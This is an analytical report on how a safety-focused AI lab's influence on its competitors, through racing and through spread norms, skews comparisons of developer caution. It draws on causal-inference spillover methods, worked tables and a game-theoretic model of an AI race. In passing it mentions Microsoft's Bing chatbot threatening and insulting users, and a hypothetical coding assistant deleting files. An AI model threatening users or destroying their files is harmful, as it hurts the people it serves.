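# How a safety-motivated AI lab's influence on its rivals biases comparisons with them

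## Why a safety-motivated lab is judged against its rivals

A safety-motivated lab is an AI developer that justifies building frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day, by saying that this makes AI safer. It argues that other companies will build such models anyway, and that a cautious company at the frontier can develop safeguards on them and show competitors that a company can be cautious and still compete. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, makes this argument most openly. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, made a similar argument earlier. A safety-motivated lab's rivals are the other frontier developers people compare it with. Anthropic's include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (until recently called xAI).

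OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for everyone's benefit, partly because they did not trust Google, the owner of DeepMind, to do so. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic and, as Global News reports, pledged a more safety-centred approach. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, under which the company's public benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity. From the start, both groups of founders justified their new lab partly by comparing it with the company already in front.

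OpenAI is now both an earlier safety-motivated lab and Anthropic's main rival. In June, Fortune (2026) recounted how the safety-focused members of OpenAI's board lost their seats after chief executive Sam Altman returned to the company, and how prominent safety researchers later left to start competing ventures. In 2025 OpenAI completed its conversion to the legal form Anthropic has always had, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

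### The claim about a world without Anthropic

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what he and his colleagues had hoped the company would achieve in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They hoped Anthropic would build AI carefully and publish safety techniques for others to adopt. Its responsible practices would attract talented people, and competitors who wanted those people would feel pressure to match the practices. Its analyses of risk would help the public oversee the industry. Amodei wrote that such a company could lower the overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top" and believes that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

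This is a large claim, and Anthropic is more guarded with investors. The prospectus for its November share sale gives the benefit of humanity as the company's purpose. But a Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), points out that Anthropic also tells investors it cannot assure them that "the expected positive impact" will come about. Lawyers put such warnings into most prospectuses, so the sentence is weak evidence of private doubt, but it describes the evidence fairly. Amodei supports his claim with the revenue and the lead over competitors that Anthropic has given up for safety, and with his experience that other companies take an interest in a practice once job candidates cite it, but neither shows what would have happened without Anthropic.

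### Why observers turn to rivals

Nobody can measure how OpenAI or Google DeepMind would have tested their models in 2026 if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed at OpenAI instead of founding Anthropic in 2021. A world where nobody builds frontier models is the wrong comparison, because OpenAI and Google would presumably have gone on building them without Anthropic. An argument that Anthropic did harm by speeding up AI development, or did good through useful safety research, therefore also needs some account of what the other companies would have done without it.

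Observers judge a safety-motivated lab against what other companies are doing now. This makes sense because frontier developers work under much the same conditions. They train similar kinds of model on similar hardware, and sometimes on each other's. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, over terms that run into 2029, for computing power from Nvidia chips. They also raise money from the same capital markets, where SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026 and Anthropic did so in November. California's SB 53, a frontier AI safety law, applies to large developers generally. When two companies face the same pressures and one behaves more cautiously, it is reasonable to suspect the difference comes from the company itself. Medical researchers reason the same way when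 they compare patients who took a drug with a control group of similar patients who did not.

People usually judge Anthropic against its rivals. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) describes the company as traditionally viewed as more cautious and safety-oriented than other frontier labs. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows Anthropic closely and often criticises it, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". He applies two standards, what other companies do and what the danger requires, and a company can meet the first, which is easier, while failing the second.

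Scorecards show the same split. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the think tank Future of Life Institute, grades nine developers on their safety efforts and ranks Anthropic first. But no company scored above a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Three of the nine failed, which makes it easier for Anthropic to stay in first place.

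The companies also compare themselves with their rivals, sometimes in the frontier safety frameworks that govern what they release. These published policies tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. By that measure, a new model adds little risk if a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. The comparison also helps to justify building models at all. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Marks, an Anthropic researcher writing in a personal capacity, gave commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors as the two reasons why companies keep going.

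### Three questions behind one comparison

Suppose that an observer has looked at the evidence and concludes that Anthropic shows more care than OpenAI. Care means how cautiously a developer acts, on a scale where higher is more cautious. A single scale is a simplification, since the Future of Life Institute graded six categories of conduct and put OpenAI ahead in one of them, risk assessment. But even with a perfect scale the observer's finding would settle less than people tend to take from it. They use it to answer three different questions:

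1. Is the lab more careful than its rivals are today?
2. Is the lab more careful than its rivals would have been without its influence?
3. Has the lab's existence made the industry as a whole more careful?

A hospital choosing between Claude and ChatGPT needs to know only how the two companies behave today, whatever the reasons for that behavior. This can be hard to find out because outsiders see only part of what a developer does. Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Same Song, New Ticker*, in the newsletter Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the new one. The complaint is serious, but better disclosure would answer it.

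Someone who wants to know whether the founders' principles made Anthropic a different kind of company needs more than disclosure. They must compare Anthropic with frontier developers it has not influenced, and there are none.

Some people who work in the AI industry worry about whether the industry as a whole is better off. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team, and quit in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) says he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He praises the company's safety precedents, published research and recent sacrifices, and does not accuse it of being worse than its competitors. Ranking Anthropic against those competitors could not remove his doubt, which is about the company's net impact.

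Amodei's statement, like Zarkesh's doubt, is about the whole industry. But Amodei is talking about risk, which depends on more than how careful developers are. If Anthropic brings dangerous capabilities forward by a year, it may raise the risk even if every developer stays as cautious as before. A finding about how careful developers are is therefore only part of a finding about risk, though it is the part that comparisons with rivals are supposed to inform.

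The three answers can easily differ. A lab could be the most careful company in an industry that it has made more careless, or it could look ordinary in an industry that became careful by adopting its methods. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, lists several arguments in the company's favour. One is that its models are less misaligned than OpenAI's, meaning that they depart less from what their developers intend. Another is that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices. CA23 is right to list these separately, because the more Anthropic has improved those competitors' practices, the smaller the visible difference between it and them.

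### Contamination

Contamination is the lab's influence on the rivals it is compared with. Medical researchers use the same word when patients in a control group get the treatment. Those patients no longer show what happens without the treatment, so comparing others with them misstates its effect. Anthropic's rivals have been exposed to Anthropic for more than five years. They compete with it for customers and staff, and they can read its safety research and policies. Their behavior today therefore doesn't reliably show what they would have done without Anthropic.

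The influence can bias the comparison in either direction. For example, a rival might test each new model for eight weeks before release if it faced no competition from the lab. The lab, which tests for six weeks, releases a strong product, and the rival cuts its own testing to two weeks to catch up. The lab now looks more careful than the rival, although it is less careful than the rival would have been without it. The race effect is the amount by which the lab's competition lowers its rivals' care, and it makes the lab look better in the comparison.

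Suppose a rival would have tested for only two weeks, but it sees the lab test for six, comes under pressure from its staff, and moves to six weeks as well. An observer who compares the two companies finds no difference and concludes that the lab is no more careful than its rival. This misses both how much less careful the rival would otherwise have been and the lab's part in changing that. The norm effect is the amount by which the lab's example, methods or advocacy raises its rivals' care, and it makes the lab look worse than it deserves.

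People who disagree about Anthropic largely agree that it pushes rivals both to raise their standards and to move faster. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the company's strategy induces others "both to race to superintelligence, and to 'the top'". Amodei sees a "real tension" because a leading company has more power to raise others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the field. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with important precedents but also accuses it of adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. None of the three measures how large either effect is.

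A race makes companies less careful only if they drop precautions to keep up. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September after four months, told Axios that he expects this of any company in a race: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His remark is a prediction based on incentives, and showing that rival companies have cut corners would require evidence from inside them.

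A lab's influence on its rivals does not bias a comparison of the companies as they are today. If OpenAI tests less than Anthropic, a customer or an inspector should act on that whatever the cause. The comparison becomes misleading when an observer assumes OpenAI would behave the same way if Anthropic didn't exist. It is even less reliable for judging the whole industry, because a gap between two companies doesn't show whether both have improved or both have gotten worse. A lab could have no lead because it raised every rival to its own level, or a large lead because it lowered standards across the industry while its own fell least.

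The same confusion can affect a lab's reasons for existing. Zarkesh writes that much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier rests on distrust of the other companies that might lead, and he worries that this gives Anthropic an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. Even if everyone at Anthropic judged its competitors fairly, contamination would still be a problem. Some of the recklessness they see may be a reaction to Anthropic, and if so, it is poor evidence that the world needed Anthropic. The opposite objection applies to Zarkesh's own change of mind. As he saw competitors come to share many of Anthropic's concerns, he found it harder to dismiss the thought that his work had done harm. But the change counts as a success for Anthropic if Anthropic caused it.

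## How the lab's influence enters the comparison

The race effect and the norm effect distort a comparison in opposite directions, and simple algebra shows by how much. Let L be the lab's care, R1 its rivals' care today, and R0 the care those rivals would have shown without the lab's influence. Observers can estimate L and R1, at least roughly, from published policies, test reports and release dates, but they can't observe R0.

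The spillover, S, is the change in the rivals' care that the lab caused. The norm effect, N, raises their care and the race effect, A, lowers it:

S = R1 − R0 = N − A

The observed gap is L − R1 and the clean gap is L − R0. Subtracting the clean gap from the observed gap gives the net bias:

net bias = (L − R1) − (L − R0) = R0 − R1 = −S = A − N

If the race effect is larger than the norm effect, the net bias is positive and the comparison overstates the lab's care. If the norm effect is larger, the bias is negative and the comparison understates it. L cancels out of the bias, which comes entirely from the lab's effect on its rivals. An inspector who spent a year inside Anthropic would therefore get a much better estimate of L without reducing the bias.

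In the earlier example, the lab tests for six weeks and its rival cuts testing from eight weeks to two. The observed gap is four weeks in the lab's favor, and the clean gap is minus two weeks. The net bias is therefore six weeks, the amount of testing the rival dropped.

### A worked example

Suppose the lab scores 70 on a scale of care from 0 to 100, and its rivals would have scored 50 without it. The gap without the lab's influence is then 20 points. The table shows what an observer would see under different kinds of influence.

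| Case | Race effect (A) | Norm effect (N) | Rivals' care today (R1) | Observed gap | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0 | 0 | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Race effect only | 15 | 0 | 35 | 35 | +15 |
| Norm effect only | 0 | 15 | 65 | 5 | −15 |
| Equal effects | 10 | 10 | 50 | 20 | 0 |

The lab behaves identically in all four cases, but its apparent lead ranges from 5 points to 35. When the two effects are equal they cancel, and the observer sees the same gap as if the lab had no influence. The comparison is then unbiased even though the lab has influenced its rival. A rival that adopted the lab's testing policy and then rushed the tests differs from one that never had the policy, even if both score 50.

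Strong influence can also reverse the apparent ranking. If the norm effect were 25 points and there were no race effect, the rivals would score 75 and the lab, at 70, would look less careful, even though the rivals would have scored only 50 without its influence. Conversely, a lab that scored 45 would be less careful than its rivals would have been without it, but with a race effect of 15 points and no norm effect, they would score 35 and the lab would still score 10 points higher.

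Inferring the clean gap from the observed gap is harder. If the observed gap is 20 points, the clean gap equals 20 plus the spillover, but the observer doesn't know the spillover. The clean gap could be 5 with a spillover of −15, or 35 with a spillover of +15.

### The no-interference assumption

Statisticians call this problem interference. When they estimate a treatment's effect by comparing treated people with untreated ones, they normally assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. This no-interference assumption is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). If it holds, each person has only two possible outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and the untreated people show what happens without the treatment.

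EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide for researchers who design experiments, explains what goes wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose a vaccination program in some villages also protects people in neighboring villages without one. The difference in health between the two groups shrinks, and the vaccine looks less effective than it is. The bias has the opposite sign to the spillover, so a program that harmed neighboring villages would look more effective than it is.

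For AI developers, the no-interference assumption means that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be exactly as careful if Anthropic didn't exist (R1 = R0 in the notation above). Few people on either side of the argument about Anthropic can accept this, since both sides believe it has changed its rivals. A supporter who thinks Anthropic improved its rivals, or a critic who thinks it made them worse, can't also use those rivals to show what the industry would be like without Anthropic.

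Ordinary competition is enough to break the assumption. Berg, Reisinger and Streitz (2020), in *Spillover Effects in Empirical Corporate Finance*, examined several standard models of how firms interact, and in every one, what happened to some firms changed the output of others. Empirical researchers often overlook this. Berg and his co-authors found 103 papers published in leading economics and finance journals in 2017 that compared treated and untreated groups over time, and only 22 of them discussed spillovers.

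Their example is a city where the price of beans rises for some coffee shops but not for others, and some customers of the more expensive shops move to the cheaper ones. In their equation, every shop has sales of 10 if no shop's costs rise. If half the shops face higher costs, those shops have sales of 7.8 and the others have sales of 11.8. The difference between the two groups is 4, but the shops with higher costs lost only 2.2. The remaining 1.8 is what the other shops gained at their expense. Someone who treated the other shops' sales as normal would estimate the damage at nearly twice its actual size. An observer who judges a lab against rivals that the lab has made more careless makes a similar mistake.

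### The same bias in econometrics

Economists often estimate a policy's effect with difference-in-differences, which takes the change over time in places that adopted the policy and subtracts the change over the same period in places that did not. *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) shows that when the policy also affects the places without it, the estimate equals the full effect on the places with the policy minus the average spillover onto the places without it. The bias is therefore the average spillover with its sign reversed, just as the net bias in a comparison of AI developers is −S.

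The two cases are alike only in the bias. Butts's method removes differences that existed before the policy began, because it compares changes rather than levels, but a comparison of AI developers as they are today does not. Even a 20-point gap free of the bias might reflect the founders' temperament, so it would not prove that their stated mission made them careful.

A positive spillover can make a policy's effect look much smaller than it is. *Three's a crowd* (De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi, 2026) studies a special economic zone in Campania, in southern Italy, where the government gave tax credits to firms in chosen industries. It estimates that the policy raised employment by about 6.8 percent in those firms and, as a side effect, by 3.8 percent in other local industries. Subtracting one from the other would give an effect of 3 percentage points, less than half the estimated effect.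 Comparing a lab with rivals that have adopted its safety methods would understate the lab's effect in the same way.

A study of the minimum wage is an example of the opposite bias. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, and the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum stayed the same. Average employment per restaurant rose by 0.59 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger subtracted Pennsylvania's change from New Jersey's, got 2.75, and concluded that the higher minimum wage had increased employment.

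Mealli and Viviens (2025) point out in *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* that most of the 2.75 comes from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvania workers crossed the border for the higher wage, New Jersey's policy may have caused part of that fall. The 2.75 would then be only the difference between the policy's effects on the two states, and the policy could have reduced employment in both, but more in Pennsylvania. Mealli and Viviens show that the comparison can't rule this out, but they don't claim that it happened.

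The same reasoning applies to a finding of no difference. Mealli and Viviens prove that an estimate of zero can mean that the policy affected neither group or that it affected both equally.

They also show that the estimate is a minimum for the true effect if the spillover is known to be positive, and a maximum if it is known to be negative. For AI developers, the clean gap would be at least as large as the observed gap if the norm effect dominates, and no larger if the race effect does. If researchers know only that the policy affects its targets at least as strongly as everyone else, they can trust the sign of the estimate but not its size. The equivalent assumption for a lab is that its influence on its rivals is smaller than the clean gap. This assumption fails in the example with a norm effect of 25 points, so the lab appears to be behind its rivals.

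Mealli and Viviens think researchers can reasonably assume the direction of a spillover when they understand how it works, as with a vaccine that protects the neighbors of vaccinated people. They warn against doing so when the spillover works through a whole market, where it may push in several directions at once. Competition between AI developers is much more like the market case than the vaccine case.

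For some policies, Butts suggests avoiding this bias by comparing places that have the policy with places far enough away to escape its effects. He applies this to federal Empowerment Zones, which gave American businesses incentives to locate in poor neighborhoods. Researchers who compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet of them found no statistically significant effect. Others compared the zones with neighborhoods that had applied and been rejected, most of them far from any zone, and found a significant fall in poverty. Butts argues that the two results are compatible if the program also helped nearby areas. The distant neighborhoods make a good comparison because they were poor enough to qualify but too far away to benefit, and frontier AI has no equivalent of them.

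### What the lab does to the industry as a whole

The lab has made the industry more careful if the average care across all frontier work, meaning the training and release of frontier models, is higher with the lab than it would be without it. Neither the observed gap nor the clean gap measures this difference.

Suppose the lab does a share w of this work, and that its rivals would have done that share if the lab had not. With the lab, average care is wL + (1 − w)R1. Without it, the rivals do everything and average care is R0. The total effect, T, is the difference:

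T = wL + (1 − w)R1 − R0 = w(L − R0) + (1 − w)S

The lab contributes its own extra care on its own share of the work, and its influence on the rivals applies to the rest. Since the clean gap equals the observed gap plus S, the formula can also take this form:

T = w × (observed gap) + S

Suppose the lab does a quarter of all frontier work. If its only influence on rivals is a race effect of 15 points, the observed gap is 35 and the total effect is 0.25 × 35 − 15, or −6.25. The lab looks far more careful than its rivals, but it has made the industry less careful than it would have been. If its only influence is a norm effect of 15 points, the observed gap is 5 and the total effect is 0.25 × 5 + 15, or +16.25. The lab looks only slightly more careful than its rivals, but it has made the industry much more careful. Judging the two cases by the observed gap would therefore rank them in the wrong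 order.

The reversal happens because, if L and R0 stay the same, each extra point in the observed gap comes from the rival becoming less careful, which lowers the total effect by 1 − w, or three quarters of a point. If the gap grows because the lab becomes more careful, the total effect instead rises by a quarter of a point for each extra point of L. An observer who sees Anthropic's lead over OpenAI grow needs to know which company changed, and why, before treating the larger gap as good news.

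When a lab does less than half of the work, a one-point change in its rivals' care affects average care more than a one-point change in its own. Our lab is 20 points more careful than its rivals would have been without it, but it does no good on balance once it lowers their care by about 6.7 points. If it did only a tenth of the work, lowering their care by about 2.2 points would cancel its benefit. A small lab can also do more good through its rivals than through its own care. With a tenth of the work and a norm effect of 15 points, it would raise average care by 15.5 points.

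Vaccine researchers worked out this formula long ago, because a vaccine can protect people who never receive it. Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, explains the effects by imagining two populations, one in which some people are vaccinated and one in which nobody is. The difference between unvaccinated people in the two populations is the indirect effect, which corresponds to the spillover. The difference between the two populations' averages is the overall effect, which corresponds to T. Halloran's "total effect" corresponds to the clean gap, not to T, because it compares vaccinated people in the first population with unvaccinated people in the second.

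In *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes*, Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) give the formula that connects these quantities and credit it to earlier work by Halloran and Michael Hudgens. The overall effect equals the vaccinated share of the population times Halloran's total effect, plus the unvaccinated share times the indirect effect. Replacing the vaccinated share with the lab's share of frontier work gives the formula for T.

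Jia and colleagues also test an assumption that has a close parallel in arguments about AI labs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers estimated how many deaths vaccines had prevented among the vaccinated, and many assumed that the true benefit must be larger because vaccines also protect other people. Jia and colleagues simulated epidemics and found that such an estimate was a minimum when the vaccine's effectiveness, the spread of the virus and its deadliness all stayed constant. When the virus became more transmissible or more deadly over time, the estimate could exceed the true benefit. They advise researchers to check the direction of the indirect effects before calling any estimate a minimum.

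The value of a safety-motivated lab's own careful work is a minimum estimate of its contribution only if its influence on its rivals is neutral or good, which is the point in dispute. A supporter of the lab might take the same shortcut and assume this, counting any influence on others as a bonus. In the case with only a race effect, the lab's share of the work times its visible lead is 8.75 points, but the total effect is −6.25, so the supposed minimum is 15 points too high.

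### What the formulas assume

The formula for net bias holds however the lab affects its rivals, since it is only a subtraction. Dividing the spillover into a norm effect and a race effect also requires assuming that the two add up, which they may not. A rival that has copied the lab's testing policy might resist competitive pressure better than one without a policy, or it might formally keep the policy but rush the tests. The size of the race effect would then depend on the size of the norm effect. Statisticians face a similar problem in networks, and *Estimating the total treatment effect in randomized experiments with unknown network structure* includes a separate interaction effect for cases where other people's treatment matters more, or less, to someone who is also treated. If the interaction is large, an observer might be able to work out S but not how much of it comes from the race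 effect.

Averaging also gives a one-point change in care the same weight at every company. If most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, a 10-point gain at a company that was already careful doesn't make up for a 10-point loss at the least careful one. The total effect would be zero even though the risk went up.

The formula for T assumes that the lab takes over a fixed share of a fixed amount of work, but competition can change both the share and the amount. A rival that cuts its testing may release products sooner and win customers from the lab, which shifts work towards the less careful company. If this reduced the lab's share from 25 percent to 20 percent in the case with only a race effect, the total effect would fall from −6.25 to −8. The lab's entry may also have caused companies to do more frontier work in total, or to do it sooner, and an average of care can't measure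 either change. The formulas treat L as fixed, although rivals can change the lab's conduct too.

Finally, R1 and R0 describe an average rival, and real rivals can react in opposite ways. Suppose two rivals of equal size would have scored 60 and 40 without the lab. The more careful one adopts the lab's methods and rises to 75, while the other hurries to catch up and drops to 25. The average is 50 in both worlds, so the average bias is zero. But a lab that scores 70 looks 5 points less careful than the first company, when the clean gap is 10 points in the lab's favor. It looks 45 points more careful than the second, when the clean gap is 30. People who compare Anthropic only with OpenAI, or only with Meta, could make large errors in opposite directions. EGAP notes in a footnote that the direction of the bias is generally very hard to guess, and that confident claims about it usually assume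 everyone responds in the same way.

### Three meanings of "without the lab"

The value of R0 depends on what people remove when they imagine the industry without the lab, though this report has so far treated it as a single number.

Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem with obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* quotes the researchers Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman, who object that the question of how long obese people would have lived at a lower weight is too vague. Exercise and liposuction both reduce weight but may affect mortality differently. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) describes how researchers can handle such cases by treating the broad cause as a collection of more specific "versions of treatment", each definite enough to have its own outcome.

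*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* criticizes Hernán and Taubman's position because that position would stop epidemiologists from studying obesity as a cause of disease. The objection has some force, since a vague question can still have a useful answer if every reasonable version of it gives roughly the same result. But when the question is about a safety-motivated lab, the versions can give results with different signs.

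One version removes the lab's founding. For Anthropic, Amodei and his colleagues stay at OpenAI in 2021. This removes the race effect and the norm effect, but it also removes OpenAI's loss of those people, who might have made the company more careful or might have lost the argument. Zarkesh's doubt and Amodei's claim are both about this version.

In another version, the organization still does safety research and campaigns for regulation, but it doesn't train or sell the most capable models. The race effect mostly disappears. Some of the norm effect remains because rivals can still read its research, but it probably shrinks, since a research institute could not show that a cautious company can also win customers. Anthropic addresses this version in a risk report, with one section on "acceleration dynamics" and another on the benefits of its "operating as a frontier AI company".

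The remaining version keeps the lab at the frontier and removes only its safety commitments. The lab competes as hard as before, so the race effect stays, but its rivals no longer have its commitments to copy. This version is the relevant one for anyone asking whether a frontier safety framework has any effect outside the company that publishes it.

To see how much the choice matters, suppose again that the race effect and the norm effect are both 10 points, so the rivals score 50 today and the observed gap is 20. Suppose also that 6 of the 10 points of norm effect would remain if the lab left the frontier, and that without safety commitments the lab would be no more careful than its rivals.

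| The industry without... | Rivals' care | Clean gap | Net bias | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lab's founding | 50 | 20 | 0 | +5 |
| its place at the frontier | 56 | 14 | +6 | −1 |
| its safety commitments | 40 | 30 | −10 | +15 |

The formula needs a small change to give the total effect in the last row. The lab still does a quarter of the work in that imagined world, so its care of 70 should be compared with its own care without the commitments, here 40, rather than with the care of the rivals who would have replaced it.

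All three rows describe the same lab and rivals, and an observer would see the same 20-point gap in each. With these numbers, three compatible conclusions follow. The founders were right to start the lab, the industry would be slightly more careful if the lab gave up frontier models for research and advocacy, and abandoning its safety commitments while staying at the frontier would be by far the worst choice.

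People who argue about Anthropic often have different versions of the company in mind. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in October between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who asked what kind of company Anthropic really is. Calvin listed, among other things, its $500 billion of deals for computing power, its in-house chip team and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied with a list that included Anthropic's support for SB 53, its strict filters on biological questions, the delay of its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate. Most of what Calvin named would disappear if Anthropic left the frontier, while much of Amodei's list would disappear if it stayed at the frontier but stopped putting safety first.

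## How a race the lab set off can flatter it

The race effect starts when the lab releases a strong model, or when competitors expect it to. A rival fears losing customers, staff or investors, so it brings its next release forward. To save time, it shortens its safety tests or moves people from safety research to product work. This makes the rival less careful, which widens the lab's lead over it in safety.

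*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, treats the middle of this chain as common. It argues that when competitors announce a breakthrough, other developers rush out their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. All of them can end up spending less on safety than they would like, without any gaining on the others.

The comparison flatters the lab only if every step in the chain holds. If a rival speeds up by dropping an unrelated product, it is no less careful than before, so the net bias is zero.

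### What a faster rival gives up

People concerned about AI safety argued over these links after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Some thought the release was a mistake because it would worsen "race dynamics". Others replied that the phrase mixed up two claims. One was that OpenAI would test its next model less before releasing it. The other was that OpenAI would move money and people from alignment research to making models more capable.

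Suppose OpenAI had responded to Claude 3 by releasing its next model three months early. It would have had to take that time from pretraining, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, safety tests, or product development. It couldn't easily have shortened training, because it would have needed a model better than Claude 3. It would more likely have shortened safety tests or product development, and only shortening the tests would have made it less careful.

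Even shorter tests would have done little direct harm if the model wasn't dangerous, and in 2024 few people expected the next one to be. The worry was that a company that shortens its tests once without bad results may do the same with a dangerous model. But a badly tested model can also make a company more careful afterwards. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted users. A similar embarrassment might have led OpenAI to test more.

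A company can't simply reassign its alignment researchers to capability work, because they have different skills from the people who make models more capable, and many chose their work because they care about safety. It can much more easily put new money, chips and hires into capability while the safety teams stay the same size. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this, because no team closes and nobody changes jobs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts this kind of diversion, of both time and resources, in a race where everyone places enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, though the paper is mainly about the United States and China.

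Claude 3 probably put little of this pressure on OpenAI. It came out a year after GPT-4 and was not far ahead of it. Google had also already published results for Gemini Ultra, its strongest model. A release that left OpenAI well behind could have made the company rethink its plans.

Some critics had a different complaint, that Claude 3 would show competitors what was possible and where to look for it. That could speed up the whole field, but learning a better training method doesn't make a company test less. The harm would come from faster progress, which the race effect does not measure.

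Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simplified AI race chose between safe and unsafe development. The experimenters varied the players' personal risk, but unsafe choices varied with the state of the race rather than with the level of risk or the players' attitudes to it. If companies behave the same way, a lab makes a rival less careful mainly by overtaking it. But the players had no safety team to overrule and no regulator to answer to, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size.

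### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

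Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety, so a team gains little by skimping when μ is large.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams are in the same position, so in equilibrium they choose the same safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a competitor is worth se to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk ε of disaster for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

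se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the safety each team chooses when μ = 1.

| Number of teams | High enmity (e = 1) | Moderate enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Suppose a safety-motivated lab joins two rivals as a third team in the model. At high enmity, the rivals' safety falls from 0.50 to 0.33, a race effect of 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The lab also chooses 0.33, so an observer sees no gap between them. The comparison still flatters the lab, because the lab is 0.17 less careful than its rivals would have been without it. The lab would look safer than its rivals only under an assumption that the model leaves out, such as that the lab refuses to lower its own safety when others do.

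Enmity in this model means how bad a team thinks a competitor's success would be, not personal dislike. A safety-motivated lab whose founders started it because they distrusted the other companies presumably has high enmity. In the model, higher enmity never makes teams safer and often makes them less safe.

### When an extra team matters

In another version of the model, every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the second team. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can hold off the challenge as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − e)s, so the highest safety it can afford is:

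s = Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

With e = 1, a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety of 0.6. If a new team enters 0.1 behind the leader, the leader's safety drops to 0.1. If the new team enters in third place, the leader's safety stays at 0.6. A lab therefore puts pressure on the leader when it gets close enough to win. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would make Δ small.

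Adding teams can lower the risk of disaster instead of raising it when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 3 percent chance of disaster for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four competitors than against one.

But the industry is safer only because a stronger team wins. Each team of a given capability is as careful as before or less so. For example, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 0.67 against one competitor and 0.33 against four. The race effect, measured as the change in rivals' care, therefore does not reverse even where the risk falls.

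An extra team makes no difference if teams gain too little by cutting corners. With μ = 2, e = 0.5 and no information about capabilities, up to four teams all choose complete safety. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, pointed out that teams may also need to be safe in some respects to be effective. For example, customers don't want a coding assistant that deletes files. This objection applies to failures that customers notice, but much less to rare or distant dangers, which are the main concern of frontier safety frameworks.

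The model also assumes that the race ends once somebody wins. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a careless company can lose customers before its next release, so real developers have more reason to protect their reputations than the teams in the model do.

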